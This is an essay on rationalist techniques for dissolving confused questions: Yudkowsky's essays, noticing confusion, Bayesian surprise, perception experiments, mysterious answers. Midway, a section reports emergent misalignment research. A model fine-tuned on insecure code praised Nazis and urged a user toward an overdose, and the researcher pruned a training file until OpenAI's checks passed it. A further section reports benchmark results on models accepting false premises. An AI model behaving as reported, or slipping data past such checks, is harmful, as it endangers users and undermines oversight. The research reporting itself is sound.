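# Rationalist techniques for dissolving confused questions

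## What it means to dissolve a question

Some questions stay open even when nobody disputes the relevant facts. A standard example is whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one is there to hear it. Two people can agree that the falling tree vibrates the air and that no one hears the vibrations, yet still argue about the answer. To dissolve such a question is to explain, step by step, the mental process that makes it feel meaningful, until nothing seems left to answer.

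Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, set out this version of the idea in 2008. He and other writers on LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009, added related techniques that work as stages of one inquiry. The inquiry starts when someone notices that something does not fit. Distrusting explanations that explain nothing keeps them from stopping too soon. Restating the claim without the disputed word shows whether the two sides disagree about anything else. Explaining the mental process then addresses whatever still feels open.

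### The argument about the tree

In *Disputing Definitions*, a February 2008 essay, Yudkowsky tells the story of the falling tree as an argument between two characters, Albert and Barry. Albert says the tree makes a sound, because every tree he ever listened to made one and he doesn't believe the world changes when he looks away. Barry asks how there can be a sound that no one hears. Albert replies that the roots snap, the trunk hits the ground, and some of the energy of the fall must go into vibrations of the air. Barry answers that there is no hearing without a nervous system that can hear. After they trade insults, neither can back down without losing face.

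Up to this point, Albert and Barry are still talking about the forest. Then, without noticing, they start discussing the word "sound" instead. Albert argues that people call a recording a "sound file", and that the file stores a pattern of vibrations in air, with no brain involved. Barry consults a dictionary, but Merriam-Webster lists both the pressure wave and the sensation, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky remarks that dictionary editors are historians of usage who record what people seem to mean by a word, including both meanings when people use it in two ways. Albert and Barry agree on practically everything that happened in the forest, but it doesn't feel like agreement to either of them.

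Yudkowsky then has a time traveller come back about fifteen minutes, to just before the quarrel starts, and suggest that both sides could describe the event in lower-level terms, as acoustic vibrations or auditory experiences, or could each invent a new word for what they used to call "sound". Barry replies that the tree makes an alberzle but not a bargulum, and asks what the next question is. Yudkowsky claims that this remedy ends a substantial fraction of disputes over categories, but concedes that it doesn't end all of them.

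The LessWrong essay *Conceptual Engineering* offers a plausible explanation for why the tree in particular confuses people. In ordinary life the wave and the experience nearly always occur together, so a single word can cover both without causing trouble. In the deserted forest the wave occurs without the experience, and everyday usage never had to settle which of the two "sound" refers to. Scientists long ago chose the wave for their own purposes. A physicist who says "yes, it makes a sound" is therefore right about the physicist's word, but Barry was using the everyday word and has no particular reason to give in.

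### Four ways to respond

A month later, in *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky distinguished between the things a person can do when faced with such a question. He paired the question about the tree with one that has troubled people more, whether humans have free will.

One response to a confused question is to try to answer it. Yudkowsky calls this a dangerous instinct and thinks amateur and ancient philosophers are especially prone to it. They collect the arguments for and against free will, weigh them, and publish a verdict. Albert and Barry do the same in the first half of their quarrel. More arguments don't settle it, because each already has good arguments for the proposition he has in mind.

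A more careful person defines the terms before answering. This works very well for the tree question, since the answer is obvious once one knows which "sound" is meant. Free will is harder to settle this way. If "free" means acting on one's own wishes without being forced, people are plainly free much of the time. If it means that nothing earlier caused the choice, the case for freedom looks much weaker. Someone troubled by the question is likely to hear both answers and still ask which is *real* freedom.

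Sometimes, though, the task is simply to settle a definition. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a court that must settle what counts as murder or as marriage to decide whether someone broke a law. Explaining why the lawyers feel so strongly would not help the judge decide. Whether a community counts an act as torture can likewise change how people treat that act.

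The third response is to reject the question and declare the argument pointless, by showing that the concept contradicts itself or that no possible observation depends on the answer. Yudkowsky thinks this verdict is correct for the tree, because Albert and Barry expect to see and hear exactly the same things whichever of them is right. But he writes, "Proving that you are confused may not make you feel any less confused," and he argues that the satisfaction of demolishing a foolish belief can hide the failure to explain it.

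None of these three responses explains why people have the argument at all. People feel that they have free will. Even if they are wrong, something in their heads produces the feeling, and a proof that free will is impossible doesn't identify it. The fourth response is to explain the argument itself by asking what kind of mental process would produce it. For the tree question, Yudkowsky offers a rough answer in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, where he compares the mind to a small neural network whose unit for the category can stay unsettled after every observable detail is known.

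Yudkowsky is strict about what counts as an explanation. Suppose someone proposes that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children. Yudkowsky calls this story bogus, and even if it were true, it would explain only why the belief spread, not how a brain produces it. He makes the same objection to an evolutionary story about the dispute over the tree, in which people who dropped an argument lost status and we inherited an instinct to quarrel over words. A proper explanation has to break the confusion into smaller pieces that are not themselves confusing, in enough detail that one can follow the thought from start to finish. This is much harder than refuting someone. Yudkowsky advises admitting this, and acknowledging that the work is unfinished when one can prove the other person wrong but cannot yet show how their brain makes the mistake.

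A question is not dissolved if the person asking it still feels at all dissatisfied or fast-talked. According to Yudkowsky, a person who has dissolved a question will know it, but a person who feels sure of having dissolved one may be mistaken, just as dreamers do not know that they dream. This is a real weakness in the test, because people also stop feeling the pull of a question when they are tired of it or have repeated a clever reply often enough to believe it, and that calm might feel much the same. The demand for a mechanism offers some protection, since a claim about how brains work, unlike a feeling of calm, can turn out to be false.

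### The Sequences

All three essays belong to what LessWrong's readers call the Sequences. They began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 and was written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. When Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, his old posts were its first content. According to LessWrong's *Original Sequences* page, the essays date from 2006 to 2009 and are called the Sequences because about half of them form series on a single theme, meant to be read in order. In 2015 an edited selection, reordered by Rob Bensinger, came out as the e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The online edition, *Rationality: A-Z*, still serves as a long introduction to ideas behind LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality,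 which teaches reasoning skills, and a good part of effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time.

Yudkowsky came to this work through AI research. He had co-founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, and his subject there was what people now call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend, even when the systems become more capable than their makers. He found it very hard to get others to follow the case for working on it. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* he recalls that "after years of bogging down" he turned in frustration to creating rationalists, people with the habits of thought needed to follow that case. He expected some of them to apply those habits to other causes, and he was content with that.

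More directly, a designer has to build a mind out of ordinary physical parts, and free will, possibility and goodness are not among them. Such words are useful to a designer only after somebody has worked out what process in a mind they stand for. The topic Yudkowsky most wanted to reach was morality. A summary of his June 2008 post *Heading Toward Morality* describes the preceding months of essays as leading up to it. The tree and free will can therefore be seen as exercises. He set free will as homework at the end of *Dissolving the Question*, calling it one of the easier conundrums, relatively speaking.

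Yudkowsky later thought he had chosen the exercises badly. In the preface to the 2015 book, he says his second-largest mistake was to use impressive, abstract problems as examples when he could have helped readers with their everyday lives. His largest was to assume that the theory was the hard part, when the hard part was finding ways to practise. He also says that reading the essays appeared to help a surprising number of people, and that "it didn't work reliably, but it worked sometimes". This is his impression of his own readers, and it does not separate the effect of dissolving questions from the effect of reading several hundred essays about science and probability.

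### Older versions of the idea

Philosophers were ending disputes by clarifying words long before 2008. Chalmers cites perhaps the most famous case, from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and moves so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, the south, the west and back to the north, he does. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he does not, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. James said that once this distinction is made, there is nothing left to argue about. His answer is a good example of the second of Yudkowsky's four responses. Chalmers calls such a case a verbal dispute, an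 apparent disagreement about a subject that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, went further and rejected whole questions. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), he imagined two geographers sent to find out whether a certain mountain in Africa is real or legendary. One is a realist, who holds that the physical world exists independently of minds, and the other is an idealist, who denies it. They would agree on the mountain's position, shape and height but still disagree about whether it is "real" in the philosopher's sense. Carnap concluded that this remaining disagreement had no factual content. He argued similarly about the relation between mind and body. Chalmers, who also wants to clear away verbal disputes, believes that more philosophical disagreements are substantive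 than Carnap did.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the philosopher's treatment of a question to the treatment of an illness. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he traced philosophical problems to words taken out of their everyday use, and he treated the problems by reminding people how they actually use those words. He wanted the problems to disappear *completely*, which is very close to Yudkowsky's test. But Wittgenstein said that philosophy must replace explanation with description, whereas Yudkowsky does not consider a question finished until the error behind it has been explained.

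Gilbert Ryle came somewhat nearer to diagnosing the error. *The Concept of Mind* (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. The visitor has taken the University for another item like the colleges, when it is the way all these parts are organised. Ryle called this a category mistake, and argued that people make it when they treat the mind as a second, ghostly thing beside the body. He classified the mistake but did not try to explain what happens in people's heads when they make it.

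General semantics is probably the closest relative of the rationalist approach in its ambition to retrain people. Alfred Korzybski launched this movement with *Science and Sanity* (1933), and it is the source of the slogan "the map is not the territory". According to the linguist Alwin Fill's *The Language Impact*, its followers believed that language seriously affects thought, often misleading people and causing needless suffering, and that anyone can learn to resist this effect by becoming aware of it. Fill adds that many scholars no longer regard the movement as a serious school. The programmer Eric S. Raymond wrote in *Me and Less Wrong* that he had long before learned techniques corresponding to much of LessWrong's method from Korzybski. In the LessWrong discussion that followed, one commenter quoted the science writer Martin Gardner, who called *Science and Sanity* a mish-mash of sound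 ideas borrowed from abler people. Another recommended the Sequences as the best modern substitute for the book.

The LessWrong version adds a demand for a mechanism, which comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began the research programme on heuristics and biases in the 1970s, studied errors of judgement to learn about the mental shortcuts behind them. In one experiment, they asked people whether letters such as K occur more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people said the first, which was wrong for the letters in the experiment. Words that begin with K are easier to recall, and people had used ease of recall to judge how common the words were. The experimenters would have learned much less from correct answers. Yudkowsky treats the quarrel over the tree as the same sort of error and asks what design of mind would make it. He uses the same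 strategy but without experiments. His network is an illustration, and he says that real neurobiology must be far more complex.

People use the word "dissolve" differently. For Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, dissolving a philosophical problem means finding that the dispute is merely verbal and declaring it over for that reason. Yudkowsky accepts that the dispute about the tree is merely verbal, but treats this as the starting point for further work.

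It is debatable how new this was. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, wrote in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) that LessWrong's standard positions had been standard for half a century among followers of W. V. Quine, the Harvard philosopher who wanted philosophy to be continuous with science. He grouped Quine, Wittgenstein and Yudkowsky as thinkers who would rather dissolve the traditional big questions than solve them. In *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia* (2012), he complained that Yudkowsky's essays cite very little, which can make their ideas seem more original than they are and makes it harder for readers to find the professional literature on the same problems.

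## Noticing that something does not fit

Albert and Barry might have avoided the rest of their quarrel if either had noticed something odd when the conversation moved from the forest to the word "sound", and had stopped to ask why. LessWrong's writers call this first step noticing confusion. It means treating the sense that something does not fit as evidence that a report one has heard is wrong, or that one's model is, meaning the beliefs one uses to predict what will happen.

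### The ambulance story

The standard example comes from Yudkowsky's *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007). He was in an internet chatroom when someone asked for medical advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had called an ambulance for chest pains, but the paramedics told him it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. Yudkowsky found this odd because he had read that ambulance crews in New York had to take even homeless people who called repeatedly just to get somewhere warm, since the company could otherwise face an expensive lawsuit. If so, the paramedics should have taken a man with chest pains to hospital.

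Then he talked himself out of it. He remembered several occasions when symptoms had alarmed him but not his doctor, and the doctor had always been right. So he told the chatroom that if the paramedics said it was nothing, it must be nothing. The explanation felt a little forced. Later the man came back and reported that his friend had made the whole thing up.

Yudkowsky blames himself for explaining the problem away after noticing it. He draws a general rule from this: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Someone who can explain why a crew would leave the patient behind as easily as why it would take him away expects nothing in particular of ambulance crews, so no story about them, true or false, could surprise that person.

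### Surprise in numbers

Probability theory gives "zero knowledge" an exact meaning. The probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to one, so it can raise one only by lowering others. A listener who knows how ambulance crews behave gives a low probability to their leaving a man with chest pains at home, and can therefore catch a false story in which they do.

Suppose that a truthful report of a call about chest pains would have this ending only 1 time in 100, while a person inventing such a story would give it this ending half the time. Suppose also that, before hearing any details, the listener thinks 5% of such reports are false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that this one is false:

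(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72

The listener began 95% sure that the man was telling the truth and should end up about 72% sure that he was not. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a forced explanation weakens the evidence. If the listener recalls some calm doctors and decides that crews leave such patients 1 time in 10, the probability of a false report drops to 21%. If he explains the ending so well that he gives it a probability of 0.5 whether the report is true or false, the probability of a false report stays at 5%, where it started.

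Confusion is informative when some other explanation, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, would have made the event less surprising. A low probability alone does not make an event suspicious. Any particular hand of thirteen cards has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion, but bridge players are not confused when they are dealt one, because no other explanation of the deal makes that hand much more likely.

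Several readers of *Your Strength as a Rationalist* thought Yudkowsky had done nothing wrong. One argued that strangers with no reason to lie rarely do, and that having read something somewhere about ambulances is weak evidence. This disputes the inputs to the calculation, which gives 34% instead of 72% if only 1% of such reports are false. Others pointed out that the friend might have refused to go, or that a serious road accident might have called the crew away. Another reader suggested telling the man to go to an emergency room if he was worried, whether or not one believed his story. That was better advice than Yudkowsky's, because even at 72% there is a better than one in four chance that somebody has chest pains and no ambulance.

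### How often people miss a misfit

Yudkowsky at least felt the strain, but people in experiments often don't. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman (1949) briefly showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

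The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise an ordinary card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but after a second they still had not recognised about a tenth of the trick cards. Until they recognised a trick card, they mostly saw what they expected. All but one of them reported at least one trick card as a normal card, and one student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of them saw compromise colours on the red trick cards, for example seeing a red six of spades as purple.

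Some students reported a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong. Six of them, while calling black hearts "spades" or red spades "hearts", complained that the symbols were upside down, which was a good clue because hearts and spades point in opposite directions on a card. Four of the six later recognised the card, and two never did. Their complaint is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of the strain that Yudkowsky ignored.

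Students recognised trick cards faster after recognising others. They needed 360 milliseconds if a trick card was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already recognised one trick card, and 84 after two or three. Earlier practice with ordinary cards did not help. Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they do not expect, but this interpretation is less secure than the timings. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only one replication of *On the Perception of Incongruity*, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their view that the findings do not fit the resistance interpretation.

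People can miss contradictions in what they read, even though reading gives them more time than a flashed card. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979), Ellen Markman gave schoolchildren short essays that contradicted themselves. In one, the bottom of the ocean was too dark for fish to see colours, yet some fish there recognised their food by its colour. Children caught more contradictions when both statements were explicit than when they had to infer one, but even twelve-year-olds judged that a sizeable share of the obviously inconsistent essays made sense. They remembered what they had read, could draw the inferences, and were not too shy to question the experimenter. According to Markman, noticing a contradiction requires a reader to store both statements, work out what follows from them, and hold the results in mind together to compare them, and the children did not do this unprompted,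 though they could.

Adults behave similarly when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson, who reported this in 1981, found an average error rate of 52.3% across only four such questions, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and asked people to judge them true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. Later experimenters found that studying the relevant facts shortly beforehand made almost no difference, with 31% missing the error after studying and 35% without. In another experiment, people read about an air crash and had to say where to bury the "surviving dead", and only 23% objected.

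Readers miss the wrong word because it nearly fits. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. People notice the error when the question names Nixon instead of Moses. *The Moses illusion* describes a two-stage explanation that researchers favour, in which readers inspect the question closely only if they first register a possible mismatch.

Being more suspicious does not necessarily make people better at telling sound questions from faulty ones. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports two experiments on this. When the experimenters printed the questions in a font that was hard to read, more people caught the Moses error, but fewer gave the correct answer to questions that had nothing wrong with them. The readers had become more doubtful in general. Someone who finds everything fishy does not have what Yudkowsky defines as a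 rationalist's strength, which is being *more* confused by fiction than by reality.

Whether adults can train this ability is uncertain. Logan Strohl, a LessWrong writer, has developed a practice called naturalism, named after nineteenth-century field naturalists. A student picks something to study, such as the moment just before an explanation starts to feel forced, and spends weeks watching for it in daily life, without trying to change or explain it at first. This resembles the card experiment in that students there improved by seeing trick cards rather than more ordinary ones. But in daily life nobody confirms afterwards whether the feeling was right, so a person may learn to notice it more often without learning how reliable it is.

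### False alarms

Yudkowsky gave an example of a false alarm in the discussion below his essay. A friend of his saw a strange blur made of half-circles with their left sides missing, and then had a violent headache. Yudkowsky, who had studied some neurology, suspected a stroke and could not understand why the nurses were so calm. She had a migraine, a common complaint whose symptoms he did not know. He knew about strokes because they matter to the study of the brain. He was right to be confused, but the error was in his own model.

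Physicists had a much more public false alarm in September 2011. The OPERA collaboration timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which is impossible according to the theory of relativity. After months of looking for a mistake, the team published the result and asked other physicists to help find one.

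The result had a significance of about six standard deviations, which made random scatter a very unlikely explanation for the gap but had no bearing on whether the clocks were right. Suppose a physicist had put the chance that neutrinos outrun light at one in a million, and the chance of an undiscovered timing error of this size at one in a hundred. Both would produce the same 60 nanoseconds, so the measurement would not change their relative odds, and the error would remain ten thousand times more probable. Earlier evidence also counted against faster-than-light neutrinos. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light, after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light, unless the effect depended on their energy.

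The OPERA team eventually found two faults. A badly connected optical cable had delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos look early, and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate had partly offset that error. In 2012 ICARUS, a second experiment at Gran Sasso, found that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, within measurement error, and OPERA's corrected result agreed.

The physicists were right to be confused and to keep believing in relativity. The essay's slogan, that either the model is false or the story is wrong, doesn't specify which part of the model is false, and here the model included the assumption that the cable was properly connected. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced the same choice twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and inferred an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, he inferred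 another planet, but it does not exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. Anomalies that reveal a flaw in a theory become famous, while the far more common ones caused by equipment faults are mostly forgotten once the fault is fixed.

### Emergent misalignment

In a recent case from AI alignment, researchers followed up an odd result that turned out to be real. In late 2024, Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying whether a language model can describe its own habits. They would fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it behaved in a particular way, then ask it about itself. One experiment used requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. A first attempt had failed because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file. Betley removed the most suspicious-looking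 examples until the file passed, which left 6,000.

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls asking the resulting model how aligned it was with human values. He doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. The model rated itself far lower than the original did, at 40 out of 100 according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. Betley then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and one of the replies was plainly hostile.

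Betley thinks they were mostly lucky. The final wording of that question gets a hostile reply only about 5% of the time, and with 2,000 training examples the effect would have been very weak. He suggests noticing confusion as one lesson, because nobody had expected the model to call itself misaligned. This is a single self-reported success, and nobody has counted how often other researchers spent a week on an odd result before finding that a bug had caused it.

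The team also had to rule out a bug. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he was sceptical at first, because fine-tuning on a very narrow task can break a model so that it answers other questions more or less at random. The team therefore trained other models for comparison. Models trained on nearly identical requests, but with secure code in the answers, gave misaligned replies at most 1 or 2% of the time. The effect also mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. The original insecure-code model lost little on a broad test of knowledge, so it was not simply broken. The misalignment seemed to depend on the code being able to harm a user who had not asked for it.

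The main model was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models. According to Quanta Magazine, after training on insecure code it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. It praised Nazis and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers in thousands of samples. Betley and his colleagues published the result in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, a name that conveys that the result was surprising but doesn't explain why it happened.

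Many people then said they weren't surprised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, wrote that most of them were misremembering what they had believed. Evans had evidence for this, because before publication the team had described the experiment to researchers who did not know the outcome and asked for predictions, and the researchers did not expect it. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls this a little survey and adds that he knows of no theory that predicted the result. Once people know an outcome, they quickly find reasons for it and lose the confusion that could have taught them something.

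OpenAI researchers proposed a mechanism within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) split the internal activity of GPT-4o into about 2.1 million components, called features, and looked for those that had become more active after training on bad code or bad advice. One of them normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened this "toxic persona" feature in the original model, it gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, such answers became rarer. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on harmful answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training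 examples were bad, although behavioural tests showed misalignment only at larger shares, so researchers could use it as an early warning.

Later experiments have supported parts of this account and cast doubt on others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for fine-tuning. Strengthening features at random did almost nothing. This proves that such a feature can cause the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works through it. In these models, the features that fine-tuning had changed most were not the most effective at producing misaligned answers.

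Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured the distance between each of 822 test questions and the average of the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training examples in another format, with the same content, cut the misalignment by about half on average. The correlation is probably stronger than it would be for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of questions and reported the best-performing layer of each network. They devised their method after the effect was known, and it predicts which questions will bring out the misalignment once someone has chosen the harmful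 training data.

It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an equally quick recovery in a smaller model. They then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared.

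### Faulty premises put to language models

Questions like the Moses question can test language models, even if most of them were trained on text about the original. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, combines 20 sets of questions, many of which a careful person would decline to answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. Of the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. One likely reason is that the training uses only problems with an expected answer and rewards the model for reaching it.

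For BrokenMath, a second test from 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Companies have since replaced these models with ones that are much better at mathematics, but skill at proving true statements and readiness to question false ones are separate abilities, as Markman's schoolchildren showed. In AbstentionBench, telling models to watch for unanswerable questions helped but did not solve the problem.

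## Explanations that only name the thing

Confusion helps only if it lasts long enough for someone to investigate it. In the chatroom, Yudkowsky explained his confusion away, though the explanation at least felt forced. Other explanations are easier to accept because they name the puzzling thing, and the name feels like an answer. In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), an examiner asks a medical student why opium makes people sleep. The student replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep), whose nature is to stupefy the senses, and a chorus declares him worthy to join the profession.

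Yudkowsky calls this a mysterious answer, a supposed explanation that names a phenomenon but predicts nothing about it. He described it in a series of short essays in August 2007, along with the semantic stopsign, a word or phrase that ends inquiry because it sounds like a final answer. People often confuse the two. LessWrong's wiki entry *semantic stopsign*, for example, defines a stopsign as a meaningless, generic explanation. The fault in a mysterious answer is in the explanation itself, and anyone can check for it by asking what the explanation predicts. But whether a word is a stopsign depends on how someone uses it, and the word may be meaningful.

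### Phlogiston and vital force

Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that escaped from a burning body as flame. In *Fake Causality*, Yudkowsky lists observations they could account for with it. Wood turned to ash because ash was what remained once the phlogiston had gone. Charcoal left little residue because it was nearly pure phlogiston. A flame in a closed vessel went out because the air had become saturated with phlogiston. He objects that the chemists brought up saturation only after they had watched the flame go out.

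Yudkowsky thinks they failed to notice because people don't keep careful track of their evidence. Someone who hears that the pavement is wet should think rain more likely, but can't then use the higher chance of rain as a new reason to believe that the pavement is wet. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A soldier in a line sees one man in front of him and one behind, and counts three. If the man behind him also reports three and the soldier adds the two counts, he gets six, because he has counted some men twice. A chemist who infers phlogiston from the heat of a fire, and then credits phlogiston with predicting that fire is hot, makes the same mistake.

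Historians and philosophers of science judge phlogiston less harshly. Its proponents recognised that burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of process. A reader of *Fake Causality* pointed out that phlogiston resembles an absence of oxygen, and much of the theory can be translated that way. For example, a chemist of 1770 thought that hot charcoal turned an ore into metal by giving it phlogiston, while a modern chemist thinks that the charcoal takes oxygen from the ore.

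The theory also yielded predictions. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley, who had come to think that hydrogen was phlogiston, reasoned that a metal's ash should absorb the gas and become metal again. He heated red lead in hydrogen with a burning lens. The gas disappeared and lead appeared. The hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the red lead to make water, which Priestley missed because he had trapped the gas over water. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists gave up the theory too soon.

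The worst problem for phlogiston theory was that metals get heavier when they burn or rust, although the theory held that they lose phlogiston. A few defenders replied that phlogiston had negative weight, a reply that fits Yudkowsky's description well. But the weight gain could only be a problem if the theory ruled something out, so he goes too far when he writes that nobody could use it to say "what you ought not to see".

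Vital force, or *élan vital*, suits his purpose better. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, he quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". A person who explains a moving hand by vital force still cannot say, without having checked, whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it. From this case Yudkowsky draws four signs of a mysterious answer:

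- The explanation satisfies curiosity without telling anyone what to expect.
- It has no moving parts, only a substance or force whose behaviour nobody breaks down any further.
- The people who offer it are proud of their ignorance and speak of the phenomenon as beyond ordinary science.
- The phenomenon is just as mysterious after the answer as before.

The first sign should count most. Newton's gravity had no moving parts either. He declined to guess at a mechanism, and Leibniz accused him of reviving occult qualities, yet astronomers could use the theory to calculate where Mars would be the following year. The last two signs concern people's attitudes, which are a poor guide. Some physicists have boasted that nobody understands quantum mechanics, while using it to calculate measurable quantities to many decimal places.

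The idea of a vital force had some content. Yudkowsky calls Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a component of urine, a major blow to vitalism. A reader asked how evidence could hurt a hypothesis that explains every outcome equally well. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a fair point, but answered that any such doctrine does rule out one thing, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. Another reader thought the vitalists might have made an ordinary false claim about what chemistry can do outside a living body. The synthesis also did less damage to vitalism than the essay suggests, since Wöhler made his urea in 1828 and one of the passages from Kelvin dates from 24 years later.

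### Words that end the questions

*Semantic Stopsigns* opens with a child asking where a rock came from. The child is told that it came from a boulder, the boulder from a mountain, the mountain from the bones of a giant, and the giant from a great abyss. When the child asks where the abyss came from, the answer is "Never ask that question."

Yudkowsky credits the idea to Jonathan Wallace, who suggested that "God" can work this way when people ask what caused the universe. Yudkowsky is puzzled that people who give this answer don't go on to ask the obvious next question, where God came from. Theologians have written a great deal about that question, so the word doesn't stop everyone from asking it. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that a word is a stopsign only in its effect on a particular person.

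His second example, "liberal democracy", is a phrase with plenty of content. Someone he knew gave it as the answer to every question about how society should handle new technologies, such as choosing children's genes. Some readers thought this example unfair, because democracies have arguably coped with hard problems better than any alternative. That may well be true, but the acquaintance treated anyone who asked about democracies' record on problems of this kind as an enemy of democracy, whereas he would have asked about Coca-Cola's record at once if somebody had proposed leaving the matter to that company.

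Yudkowsky identifies a stopsign by the failure to consider the obvious next question. One commenter wanted to count only refusals to consider it, because nobody has time for every question and a person may reasonably set aside the Big Bang to work on ethics. This is a sensible amendment, though an outsider will often find it hard to tell a refusal from a lack of time. Yudkowsky also warned readers not to use "it's just a stopsign" as an all-purpose reply to things they dislike, which would also be a way to avoid asking further questions.

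### Why a name feels like an explanation

Part of the trouble is that people don't realise how shallow their own explanations are. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four of these, tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

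Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanations. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain the error. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistakenly answer an easier question. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and a person who can do that may feel they understand the speaker. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

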